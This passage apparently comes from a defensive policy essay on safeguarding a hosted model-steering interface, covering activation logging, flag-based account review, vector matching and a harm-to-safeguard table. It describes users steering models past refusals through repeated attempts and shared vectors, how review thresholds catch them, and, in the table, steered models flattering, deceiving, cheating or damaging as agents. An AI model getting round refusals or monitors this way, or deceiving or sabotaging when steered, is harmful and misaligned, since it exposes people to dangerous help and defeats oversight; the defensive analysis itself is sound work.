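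Logging activations would also add to the provider's privacy obligations. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out that a system that logs activations effectively holds a lossless copy of the user's input, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the data-protection rules for prompts should also apply to activations. The provider can usually recompute activations from the logged text and steering vector, so it rarely needs to store them.

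Logs are useful partly because harmful features generalise poorly. At the average compliance rates in the two versions of Korznikov and colleagues' paper, 4.6% and 11%, a user would need roughly 9 to 22 attempts to get the model to comply with one particular request. Each attempt gives an input classifier another chance to flag the request, and the attempts leave a distinctive pattern in the logs, with the same harmful prompt repeated with different steering vectors.

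*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Each query looks plausible and carries only a weak signal, but the signals add up over a window of requests.

Suppose classifiers flag 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests and 2% of those from someone looking for a way past refusals, and the provider reviews any account with at least three flags in 200 requests. If flags are independent, the provider reviews about 76% of the people looking for a way past refusals and 0.015% of ordinary users. These rates are invented, and real flags cluster, so a chemist or a refusal researcher could easily reach three in an afternoon. A person should therefore read the log before anyone loses access.

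Account review is less effective once people share a working vector, because a new user can succeed at the first attempt. The provider can also compare incoming vectors with those it has already linked to misuse. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a connection. But two people who steer towards the same harmless concept may also get similar vectors, so a match wouldn't prove bad intent.

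Charnock and colleagues suggest controls from other industries for outside evaluators, and several would suit a steering interface. Audit trails record who did what, temporary accounts expire automatically, and each person gets only the access their work requires. These controls reduce researchers' privacy and convenience somewhat but don't change their experiments. Logging is therefore one of the limits that hinder research least, although some harmful text may reach a user before anyone acts on the logs.

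The table matches each kind of harm with the safeguards that can act on it.

| Harm | What a text classifier can do | What else can act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons or hacking help in plain text | Block most of it, if its rules cover the subject | Limits on strength, layers and vectors, which reduce the number of drafts |
| Fraud, harassment and other subjects outside the strong classifiers | Block some of it, if the provider adds a broad classifier | The same limits, and steering only when the unsteered model doesn't refuse |
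| Answers equally useful to honest and malicious users | Recognise the subject but not the purpose | Vetted access |
| A harmful task split over many sessions | Flag an occasional session | Logs and account review |
| Disguised output | Catch some of it, especially when it reads the prompt as well | Logs and account review |
| Flattery or deception by a steered model | Little, unless its rules cover conduct and it has the facts | A ban on customer-facing use |
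| Cheating or damage by a steered agent | Catch some of it, if it compares the actions with the task | Limits on tools and file permissions |
| Text recovered from returned activations | Nothing, because it never reads them | Withholding activations for blocked responses and hidden reasoning |
| Harmful text that a misled probe lets through | Block most of it, if it reads all steered traffic | A lowest steerable layer |
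| Misuse of an open model that users run themselves | Nothing | Nothing on the hosted service |
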